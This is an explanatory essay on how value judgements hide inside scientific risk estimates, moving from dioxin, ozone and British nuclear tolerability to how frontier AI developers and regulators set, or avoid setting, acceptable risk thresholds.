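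Rudner had already considered this reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and that she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

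Jeffrey and Rudner disagree less about safety thresholds than it appears, because neither believes that evidence alone can determine whether to use the vaccine. Jeffrey leaves the weighing of errors to the doctor and the vet, while Rudner thinks the scientist has already done some of it. They disagree about whether the estimate is free of moral judgement. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she strengthens it and defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

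### Dioxin and the values inside an estimate

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that the people who use an estimate often do not see the choices behind it. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In the most influential study, published in 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical gave female rats one of three daily doses for two years, then compared their livers with those of undosed rats.

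The researchers first had to choose a significance level. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to unnecessary costs for industry, and missed effects lead to illness. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Pathologists then had to decide which livers had tumours, and three reviews of the same slides gave very different counts. For the 50 rats on the middle dose, the original study counted 20 with tumours, a 1980 review for the EPA counted 27, and a 1990 review for the paper industry counted nine. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review used newer categories but still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine later relaxed its dioxin regulation because of their results.

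Douglas argues that a pathologist who is unsure whether a slide of rat liver shows a tumour has to consider the consequences of being wrong. If she counts every borderline case as a tumour, dioxin may look more dangerous than it is, and if she counts none, it may look safer. Hiding the doses from her would often solve the problem, because she would then make the same errors for dosed and undosed rats. But the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise, and most of the borderline cases were among them.

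The scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. At the higher doses, almost all the livers with tumours were also poisoned, so the tumours might be a side effect of damage that doesn't occur at low doses. But a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, because that would add only half a case on average. The same increase among ten million people would add 100,000 cases. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which extrapolated the risk down to zero dose, as the linear no-threshold model does for radiation.

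When the evidence fits both models, a regulator needs a default. A regulator who assumes that no dose is safe has chosen to risk unnecessary regulation rather than unnecessary cancers. This may well be a good decision, but the resulting risk estimate includes a margin of caution that does not come from the rat data. If another official adds a further margin when setting the limit, the public bears the burden of both, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

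An estimate also depends on which harms it counts. Douglas notes that until the late 1980s people generally thought cancer appeared at lower doses than any other effect, so a limit strict enough to prevent cancer would prevent everything else. This is disputed for dioxin. If dioxin causes other harms at a lower dose, a limit based on an accurate estimate of cancers alone could still leave people unprotected.

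Missing data raise the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher follows 200 workers at a chemical plant and loses contact with 20. Nine of the other 180 fall ill, which is 5%. If all the missing workers are healthy, the true rate is 9 in 200, or 4.5%. If they are all ill, it is 29 in 200, or 14.5%. Finding out why they left would narrow the range. Until then, a researcher who reports only one of these figures is choosing whether to risk understating the rate or overstating it.

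Douglas argues that values may affect only how much evidence a scientist demands. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is never evidence that it is. A scientist doesn't need to consider values when there is almost no chance of error or when an error would affect nobody outside her field.

Critics doubt that this is enough protection. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets moral values help justify hypotheses must also accept some practices that make published results unreliable, such as bias in favour of a study's funder. The 1990 dioxin review illustrates the concern, since the paper industry paid for it and it found the fewest tumours, although the newer categories may explain the low count. If pathologists may consider the consequences when they classify a doubtful slide, a company could hire those who worry most about the cost of regulation. Publishing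 a rule for doubtful slides in advance would make this harder, but somebody would still have to choose the rule.

### Betz's defence of hedged reports

Betz thinks scientists can avoid such choices by stating their uncertainty. In the dioxin case, they could report the whole range of tumour counts, use both models, and repeat the analysis at several significance levels. They could also make their conclusions conditional, as in "if you accept this rate of error, the limit is X". His motive is democratic, since he thinks elected institutions should decide a society's goals and can't do so if a few experts have already built their own goals into the evidence.

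In a later book, Douglas replied that a scientist who describes her uncertainty still has to judge that the description is accurate enough, which is a moral judgement. Betz answers that she can weaken her claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. For example, "We cannot rule out harm at this dose" may be almost certain even when nobody can put a probability on the harm. He cites the IPCC's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution. It recommends a different kind of statement for each level.

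This is good advice for the dioxin scientists. If they had reported results from both models, regulators would have seen that the choice of model could change the limit a hundredfold. But claims become less useful as scientists hedge them to be more certain. The claim that dioxin might harm somebody at a very low dose is almost certainly true, but it does little to help a regulator choose between two limits. A scientist therefore has to decide how much vagueness to accept in exchange for more certainty. Betz acknowledges the worry that very cautious advice could lead to worse decisions, but finds no detailed evidence that it does.

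Most philosophers of science now seem to disagree with Betz. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that belief in value-free science appears to have become less common since 2000. However, the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on who is right. Even if scientists could write a perfectly neutral report, a regulator would still have to turn its ranges into a single limit, and Betz himself leaves it to elected representatives to decide how cautious to be.

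### No conflict, settled values and open values

A better objection to the argument is that many engineering decisions don't require anyone to weigh one harm against another. Suppose an engineer can carry chlorine across a plant in a welded pipe or in a pipe with eight bolted joints. The welded pipe leaks less often and is cheaper to install and maintain. Choosing it saves money even if the other pipe would never have leaked, so A is negative, and under the formula she should choose the welded pipe at any probability of a leak. The engineer does prefer fewer leaks and lower bills, but the facts are enough for practical purposes because the welded pipe is better on both counts, however she weighs them.

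She needs to check that the welded pipe would not move the risk to other people, such as workers who have to repair it in a cramped tunnel.

Some numbers matter mainly because everyone uses the same one. Several diameters would work equally well for a fire hose coupling, but hoses from one town have to fit the hydrants in the next. There may be nothing moral to argue about in choosing the diameter, and once the towns agree on one, an engineer just looks it up. Other conventions hide a trade-off. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of tests for an antibiotic-resistant infection, used a 50% threshold as a "neutral" reference point. The researchers recognised that this threshold treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would want when treating a patient.

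In other cases, a law or contract has already settled the value choice. Suppose a radiation source would expose a neighbour to 8 millisieverts a year, the legal limit is 1 millisievert, and every 6 centimetres of concrete halves the dose. Three halvings bring 8 down to 1, so the wall must be at least 18 centimetres thick. The engineer can calculate this without an opinion about how much radiation people should have to bear, because legislators have decided that. The thickness follows from their decision even if it is a bad one. British law would also require her to consider a thicker wall, but no statute fixes the disproportion factor, so that part of the problem is not settled.

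A value is open when people have to trade one harm against another and nobody with the authority to set the weights has done so. Suppose a chemical plant has a gas alarm that shuts down production, and a real leak occurs once every ten years on average. The engineer has tested two settings for the alarm.

| Alarm setting | Needless shutdowns per year | Share of real leaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 12 | 1 in 1,000 |
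| Low sensitivity | 2 | 1 in 100 |

High sensitivity causes ten more needless shutdowns a year and prevents 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.0009 missed leaks. If each shutdown costs £5,000, the company pays about £56 million for each missed leak it prevents. If a missed leak would kill ten people, it pays about £5.6 million per death prevented. A company that values preventing a death at £2 million would reject the sensitive setting in an ordinary cost-benefit test, but would have to adopt it if the test used a disproportion factor of 3. More testing would improve the figures in the table and could show whether frequent false alarms lead workers to ignore real ones. It would not show how much the company should pay to prevent a death, and who is entitled to decide that is a separate question.

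Some choices are hard to classify as questions of fact or value. Suppose a town hires an engineer to design a wall against a "100-year flood", a water level that the river has a 1% chance of reaching in any year. The river records cover just 40 years and have a gap in the wettest winter, when a flood washed away the gauge. So although the contract seems to settle the value choice and leave only a calculation, the engineer must also decide how to fill the gap. If she uses an average winter, the wall has to be 4.6 metres high. If she assumes that the missing flood was the largest on record, it has to be 5.2 metres high and costs another £3 million.

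The town has decided how often it will tolerate a flood, but not whether it would rather risk a wall that is too low or one that is too expensive. If the engineering code prescribes a way to fill gaps in the records, she can follow it, and that choice is already made. If it doesn't, she could do what Jeffrey recommended for the vaccine and give the town both heights, with the cost of each and the assumption behind it. If she picks one herself and writes only "4.6 metres" on the drawing, the town will probably think it is the result of a calculation.

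## Value choices presented as technical findings, and who should make them

An engineer who writes only "4.6 metres" on her drawing may not realise that she has made a choice for the town. Agencies that regulate poisons make similar choices in almost every standard, sometimes knowingly. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argues that an agency exaggerates how much science contributed to a standard and so avoids having to answer for the policy decisions in it.

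American laws on toxic substances often tell an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks. The agency first turns this standard into a number, such as one extra case of cancer per million people, which is clearly a decision. It then has to find the concentration that carries this risk. Wagner uses formaldehyde in drinking water to show that this second step also involves many decisions, although it seems purely scientific.

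| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Do benign tumours in the test animals count, or only malignant ones? | A policy choice |
| How many animals develop tumours at high doses? | An experiment |
| Which model predicts the effect on animals at low doses? | A policy choice between models that science allows |
| How much more sensitive are people than animals? | A policy choice, often a factor of 100 |
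| How much water does an adult drink? | A measurement |
| How much formaldehyde does the body absorb? | A policy choice between models that science allows |

The value choices are interspersed with the measurements, so only someone who knows the science can pick them out. Their effects also multiply. In an analysis of the solvent perchloroethylene that Wagner cites, experts tried just two values for each of three such choices, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. By comparison, a public debate over whether to allow one cancer per million people or one per 100,000 would concern a tenfold difference.

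### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Many of these choices arise from questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Two decades earlier, the nuclear physicist Weinberg (1972) called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science*. One of his examples is whether 1.5 millisieverts of radiation causes mutations in mice. If the effect seen at high doses falls linearly with dose, this amount should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Confirming that directly with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

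Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can combine the failure rates of valves and control rods to estimate, say, one accident per 10 million years of operation. Checking that estimate would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time. The engineers also cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

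Weinberg put questions of value, such as which research deserves public money, in the same category, although he noted that they concern what is valuable rather than what is true. This makes the category too broad. An experiment with enough mice would show the unknown effect of a tiny dose, but not whether a rise of half of one per cent matters. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a related distinction between questions that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. A regulator can fund research on the second kind.

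Until the research is done, the regulator has to make an assumption about the effects of small doses, and that assumption is a value choice, as it was for dioxin. Weinberg thought scientists' one crucial duty in such debates was to make clear where the science ends. He complained that in the bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question went beyond science.

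### Ozone, lead and formaldehyde

Wagner draws her evidence mainly from other scholars' case studies of American agencies. The best documented case is the Environmental Protection Agency's 1979 standard for ozone. The agency's scientists could not agree on a safe level, and the evidence was compatible with anything from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House staff worried about the cost of a strict standard, while health advocates inside the agency wanted to keep the existing 0.08. Douglas Costle, who ran the agency, settled on 0.12. He later told an interviewer that whatever number he picked, people could have argued for another, and that the decision was "a value judgment".

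The agency's published explanation gave a different impression. It contained fifteen pages of scientific justification, attributed the choice to the administrator's "informed scientific judgment", and covered the economic effects in four sentences. A federal court upheld the standard because the agency had considered the relevant studies rationally.

Wagner believes that in other cases nobody sets out to mislead. When the agency chose a safe level of lead in blood in 1978, levels from 30 to 38 micrograms per decilitre were equally plausible. It chose 30 and cited "sound principles of preventive medicine". The political scientist Shep Melnick, whose research she uses, suspected that 30 appealed partly because it is a round number, 25% below the previously recognised threshold of 40.

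Her most serious example is formaldehyde. In 1982 the agency declined to regulate it and presented the decision as almost entirely scientific. But it had dropped formaldehyde as a priority seven months before the memorandum that set out the science, and its officials had held closed meetings with the industry. After congressional hearings and a change of leadership, the agency reached the opposite conclusion in 1984 on the same evidence.

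These cases show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Wagner had no detailed accounts from the 1990s, and inferred from agencies' unchanged incentives that they were still doing it. She also defines policy broadly, as virtually any decision that does not rest on experiments, and counts large disagreements between scientists as trans-scientific. A toxicologist who prefers one model because its biology seems more plausible could therefore count as making policy, though her choice may be a scientific judgement.

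Even an opponent of strict regulation might accept that officials present value choices as technical findings. Conrad (2003), who was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, which represents companies that safety standards restrict, called this argument "fundamentally correct in many cases" in *The Reverse Science Charade*. Officials can also do the reverse, calling a question a matter of policy to avoid looking at evidence that could answer it.

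### What agencies gain and what it costs

Wagner attributes the charade to incentives rather than incompetence. She argues that no agency acting in its own interest would reveal its policy choices, because American law and politics punish agencies that do. Congress gives vague instructions. The public wants both near-total safety from poisons and less regulation of business, so an official who announces how many cancers he has allowed in order to save jobs will anger almost everybody.

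Agencies must also respond to public comments. One proposed rule on new chemicals drew 192 commenters who raised 400 separate issues, and the Environmental Protection Agency needed 300 pages to reply. Fewer people can take part when the language is technical, because a group without its own scientists will struggle to follow the argument.

The courts give agencies a stronger incentive to present value choices as technical findings. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, set a limit for benzene and admitted that it could not quantify the cancer risk. The Supreme Court rejected the limit in 1980. The leading opinion required the agency to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million was more likely than not to pose a significant risk. Other agencies concluded that they needed precise figures even when they did not trust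 them. Yet judges who demand a technical explanation seldom examine it closely if the agency says the question is at the frontiers of science. An agency is therefore safer attributing a decision to its scientists' judgment than presenting it as the agency's own choice.

The law sometimes prevents officials from being candid about their reasons. A year after the ozone decision, a federal court confirmed that the agency could not consider costs when it set such standards. If cost influenced Costle's choice of 0.12, he could hardly have said so in the official explanation. When legislators demand a purely scientific standard and science cannot provide one, some pretence is almost inevitable.

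Campaigners and companies could expose the hidden value choices, but they often prefer to argue about science too, because accusing an opponent of bad science persuades more people than saying that he is less cautious than you are. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported that Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, would cause 910 cancers per million children among heavy consumers. A group funded mainly by industry replied with an advertisement saying there was no scientific evidence that approved pesticides caused illness. The campaigners and the government disagreed largely about how potent Alar was and how many apples children ate, and much of that disagreement rested on assumptions.

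Some scientists refuse to impose their own values on a national standard and keep looking for evidence, which can delay the standard indefinitely. Others fill gaps in the evidence with their own values, either because they think nobody else will make the decision or because they enjoy making policy without supervision.

Wagner blames the charade for long delays and for shutting out the public, judges and even senior officials, who can't challenge a value choice when it is hidden in a technical finding. She calculates that by 1987 agencies had issued less than 15% of the standards that science-based laws required. Laws that required companies to use the best available technology produced about three times as many standards in the same time. This comparison doesn't isolate the charade's effect, because even an honest agency would find it easier to choose a technology than to estimate a risk.

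Her remedy is to require agencies to separate the science in each standard from the policy, and to have courts check whether they have done so accurately. This would have helped with ozone, because the agency could have listed on a single page the levels the evidence allowed and its reasons for choosing 0.12. It would also be a useful test of the same agency's 2026 decision to stop pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, for which it cited scientific uncertainty.

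### Separating assessment from management

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had already proposed this kind of separation in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how likely and how large a harm is, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it. Assessment has four steps: identifying the hazard, working out how harm changes with dose, estimating people's exposure, and describing the resulting risk. In risk management, officials also consider cost, law and politics.

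The council listed dozens of points at which assessors have to choose an assumption that evidence cannot settle, and recommended that they explain each choice in writing. It did not claim a clean division between facts and values, though people often remember it that way, and it advised against moving assessment and management into separate organisations. According to Wagner, a later committee of the council found in 1994 that the Environmental Protection Agency often still failed to explain its assumptions.

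In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council revised its approach and wanted the people affected by a decision to discuss with scientists and officials, from the beginning, which harms to study and which assumptions to use. A separation that brings the public in only at the end leaves them out of some of these choices. For example, if a town is worried about asthma in its children and the assessors count only cancers, a debate about the acceptable number of cancers will not address the town's concern.

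The earlier model protects the estimate from people who want a particular answer, as some officials apparently did with formaldehyde. This protection is easy to lose, but residents and companies can help choose the questions without influencing the results if everyone agrees on the questions and the main assumptions before the scientists begin.

### Tolerable nuclear risk in Britain

Britain is now arguing about who should make these choices for nuclear power. In 1992 HSE wrote that final judgements were not for experts alone but for the people who bear the risks, yet its own officials proposed the numbers. Fingleton argues that it is the government's job to judge how society values nuclear power's benefits and risks, but that it never gave a clear enough answer and regulators had to fill the gap.

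He gives an example from 2006, when nuclear inspectors revised their safety principles and lowered their dose targets. They did so because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk from radiation "did not change significantly". (The target of 0.02 millisieverts for people outside a site dates from 1992, so the reductions must have affected other targets.)

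A regulator can reasonably expect new plants to match what existing ones achieve. Weinberg described regulators in the United States doing the same, lowering their limits because new reactors could emit a hundredth or less of what the old standards allowed. But this practice can turn every improvement into the next target, whether or not the extra safety is worth its cost. Requiring the industry to do whatever it can is a value choice, and in 2006 inspectors made it in what they presented as a technical revision.

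Fingleton also presents a value choice as a technical finding when he writes that British radiation targets are stricter than needed to "ensure the safety of the public". The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from nature and medicine, and he notes that a transatlantic flight adds 0.08, four times the yearly objective for someone living near a nuclear power station. Such comparisons show how small the objective is, but they cannot show that a higher dose is safe enough. His taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so it was not neutral on the question.

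In Recommendation 6, he asks the three government departments responsible for energy, defence, and work and pensions to define tolerable nuclear risk, taking into account society's demand for what the nuclear sector produces, and to review the definition periodically. Ministers would also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already "as low as reasonably practicable", unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. This would relax the operator's present duty below that level. In Recommendation 7, he asks regulators to align their numerical targets with the new definition. Both recommendations had a deadline of June 2026.

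The government accepted the recommendations in principle and published its implementation plan in March 2026, but no definition had appeared by the end of June. In July, ONR opened a consultation proposing an off-site figure of 0.1 millisieverts while a government panel was still considering what risk is tolerable. The regulator has therefore proposed a number before ministers have said what it should represent, which reverses the order Fingleton recommended. In early October 2026 the government still appeared not to have published a definition, so the levels HSE proposed remain the working standard.

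### Engineers, regulators, ministers and neighbours

Engineers can claim authority because they understand the plant. They know which improvements are possible and what each would cost, and they are often the only people who notice that a calculation contains a choice. If a minister demanded zero risk, engineers could explain why no design would achieve it.

An engineer can know how often a valve fails without knowing how much a neighbour's safety is worth. Weinberg quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who warned that experts' judgements on human problems carry "a scheme of values which has no special validity". Some experts agree. Members of the National Research Council's 1994 committee considered advising the Environmental Protection Agency on which policy assumptions to adopt. According to Wagner, most of them declined because they worried that their own biases might not match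 the public's values.

Independent regulators can apply one standard to every site, keep it when governments change, and stay separate from those who promote the industry. HSE said in 1992 that it could grant or refuse a nuclear site licence without interference from government departments or the nuclear industry, unless a minister directed it in a specific matter. A commission with members representing employers, workers, local authorities and the public oversaw HSE, but the law barred the commission from telling HSE how to decide any particular case.

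But regulators are not elected, and their independence can hide their own bias. Fingleton argues that regulators are too cautious because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. Regulators are also not reliably consistent. Wagner reports that two American agencies drew different conclusions from the same studies of benzene, and that official guidelines on cancer risk changed predictably from one president to the next.

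Ministers have the advantage that voters can remove them. They can also weigh nuclear safety against hospitals, flood defences and energy bills, which a nuclear regulator has no authority to do. Somebody responsible for the whole budget should decide how much safety the country buys.

However, ministers often want the project to go ahead. Of the three departments named in Recommendation 6, one promotes nuclear power and another runs nuclear submarines. A definition that weighs society's demand for electricity could easily come to allow more risk when the government is short of power stations. The few thousand people who live near a site may also have little effect on a national election. Politicians are not always more open than officials either, as the White House's part in the ozone standard shows.

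The people exposed to a risk have the most direct claim to make these choices, because they are the ones who may die. They may also know things experts have missed, such as which footpath children take past the fence. Weinberg expressed this with the saying that someone whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something.

Yet neighbours disagree among themselves. In the 2013 survey of 30 risks, participants agreed less about how much each risk should change than about how large it was. Giving neighbours the final decision would also let them refuse a plant that benefits millions of others, or accept one because the town badly needs jobs. People may also misjudge rare accidents. Weinberg observed that each unlikely failure seemed more plausible once the public began to discuss it.

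Evidence on how public involvement affects safety limits is thin, but it gives little support to the fear that ordinary people would ruin them. HSE published a first version of its tolerability document in 1988, invited comments and printed them all. The Hinkley Point C inquiry then examined the document closely, which led to the stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations, though that figure came from Barnes, who led the inquiry, rather than from a vote of local people.

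Weinberg thought public debate, which the Soviet system did not allow, had made American reactors safer. In the early 1970s, American reactors had containment shells to hold in radioactive material after an accident, while Soviet pressurised water reactors had until recently been built without them. He attributed some of this difference to public debate. The countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Chernobyl reactor, a different Soviet design, had no full containment building when it exploded in 1986.

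Inviting public comment also achieves little if officials do not take it seriously. Wagner cites a survey of staff at Minnesota's environmental agency in which 48% considered industry's data reasonably accurate, but only 3% thought the same of citizens' data. Residents who want to challenge an estimate may therefore need money to hire their own experts.

Nobody on this list has a good claim to make the whole decision. Ministers have the best claim to set the general level, since it commits the whole country's money, but ministers who promote an industry should not set it alone. Before they decide, the regulator could publish its advice, with the options and the likely deaths under each, and a panel of residents living near existing and proposed sites could publish its own. A fixed limit on individual risk would stop the majority from imposing greater risks than that on those residents to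 get cheaper electricity. The regulator would then apply the level to each site without further instructions from ministers. If ministers chose a level five times higher than the regulator had advised, they would have to defend it in Parliament as their own decision.

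## How much risk from AI systems their developers and regulators accept

Nuclear operators must meet limits set by someone outside the company, while the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly set their own. In their published limits, these companies usually describe what a system can do and seldom state how much harm they would accept or how likely they would allow it to be.

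### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a particular harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards.

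Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test what a system does. But the harm a system causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society is prepared. Anyone who sets a capability threshold therefore accepts some level of risk without stating it.

Suppose a company adds safeguards once its system answers 60% of the questions correctly in a test about growing dangerous viruses. It would sell a system without them if the system scored 59%. Suppose also that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon with that system's help, and that its help raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000.

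extra attacks per year = groups trying × added chance of success

20 × 0.0001 = 0.002

The company's policy mentions only a test score, but the company has accepted a risk of about one extra attack every 500 years. That is ten times as often as HSE would allow a single industrial site to have an accident that kills 50 or more people. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the same test score would mean accepting about one extra attack every 50 years.

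A company that started from the risk it would accept would do the calculation in reverse. If it would accept one extra attack in 10,000 years, it would need safeguards once the added chance of success for each of the 20 groups reached 0.0001 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million. It would then need to find the matching test score. The number of groups and the effect of the system are estimates, but the limit of one extra attack in 10,000 years is the company's choice.

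A risk threshold also needs to specify which dangers it covers and over what period. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. For AI, Koessler and colleagues note that counting harm over 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning. But it would leave out harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

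### What governments ask for

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or how people would use the system, so no company had to state a probability. More companies joined later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that have published a safety framework and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised one but have not published it.

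The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment, to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole, but the Act does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems can show they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that the code calls for risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for a system that improves after testing, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing a system.

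The code specifies procedures but does not set how much risk is acceptable. A developer may estimate risk with a word such as "moderate", or with a probability combined with a sum of money. The code's example of a numerical estimate, "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", contains only placeholders, and the developer has to supply the figures.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. The fines make the frameworks enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to be vague. It would be easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to keep the risk "low".

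Under all these rules, developers choose how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets the permitted frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues believe that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk for AI too, although ministers and the people exposed to the risk also have a claim to decide.

### What developers have published

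Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers first scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

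Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the twelve companies combined a level of harm with the probability of that harm they would accept.

| Developer | Harm described in the framework | Probability the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Particular outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Not stated |
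| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

xAI's figure for deaths is lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't make xAI more cautious. A company that accepted a 1 in 10 chance of 200 deaths would be accepting 20 deaths on average. One that accepted a 1 in a million chance of 5,000 deaths would be accepting an average of 0.005. Without the probabilities, nobody can tell which limit is stricter. Nor can a company mean that any chance of such a harm is intolerable, because it could then never release a powerful system.

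Some frameworks contain numbers, but these can belong to capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a system that speeds up AI research enough that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with the speedup sustained for several months. This threshold describes the capability fairly precisely but doesn't specify how likely such a system is to hurt anyone. Other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a system might give an attacker, without defining "meaningful".

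Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It described those thresholds as exploratory. This is more candid than inventing a figure, but it gives outsiders no criteria for checking a release.

The scores are limited evidence because they measure what companies put in their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, a document about a system and its test results, though it had promised to share such results. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it comes from industries with decades of experience. But a company doesn't need that experience to state a probability, and Meta's 22% on risk tolerance is low even for a young industry.

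Frameworks can also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy and gave it 50%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to halt development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. A published risk tolerance would let outsiders see whether a company accepts more risk than before, though it would not prevent such changes.

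### Risk compared with a moving baseline

Many developers consider only marginal risk, the risk a system adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually right for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, if the increase is measured in absolute terms. Percentages can mislead because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

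How dangerous an AI system looks can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare a new system with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous system or a competitor's. Companies have not agreed on which baseline to use.

Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new system may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the systems already on sale. Ten releases could then raise the yearly chance by 1 in 100 without anyone breaking the rule. If developers instead measured from a fixed date before the first release, the second system would already exceed the limit. These developers gain from dividing up the risk, as a builder does by splitting a housing estate into several planning applications.

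European transport regulators also use a relative standard, under which a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. This prevents risk from rising from one railway to the next. If a rule instead allows each new AI system to be slightly riskier than the latest one, risk can keep rising, because each increase becomes part of the next baseline.

The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had released equally dangerous capabilities without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If the rival's system is already available to everyone, withholding a second one may indeed prevent little harm. But if two companies have not yet released their systems, each could expect the other to do so and conclude that its own would add no risk. Both could then release, creating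 a danger that neither takes responsibility for.

### Jones's calculation of an acceptable extinction risk

Some researchers worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much of this risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumed that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year but also bring a constant yearly chance of extinction. The longer people use it, the richer they become and the less likely they are to survive:

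consumption after T years = starting consumption × e^(growth rate × T)

chance of survival = e^(−yearly extinction risk × T)

Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the lives put at risk. Jones shows that this is true as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

For the left side, he used the value of a statistical life. About $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, roughly six times what an average American consumes. For the right side, he first assumed a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which gives 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Since 6 is less than 10, people should start using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to yearly consumption, and they should stop when the left side reaches 10.

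How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones represents it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling improves it half as much as the one before.

With today's consumption set to 1, the left side is 6 + ln(consumption) when γ is 1. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When γ is 2, the left side is (7 × consumption) − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level.

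| Curvature (γ) | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
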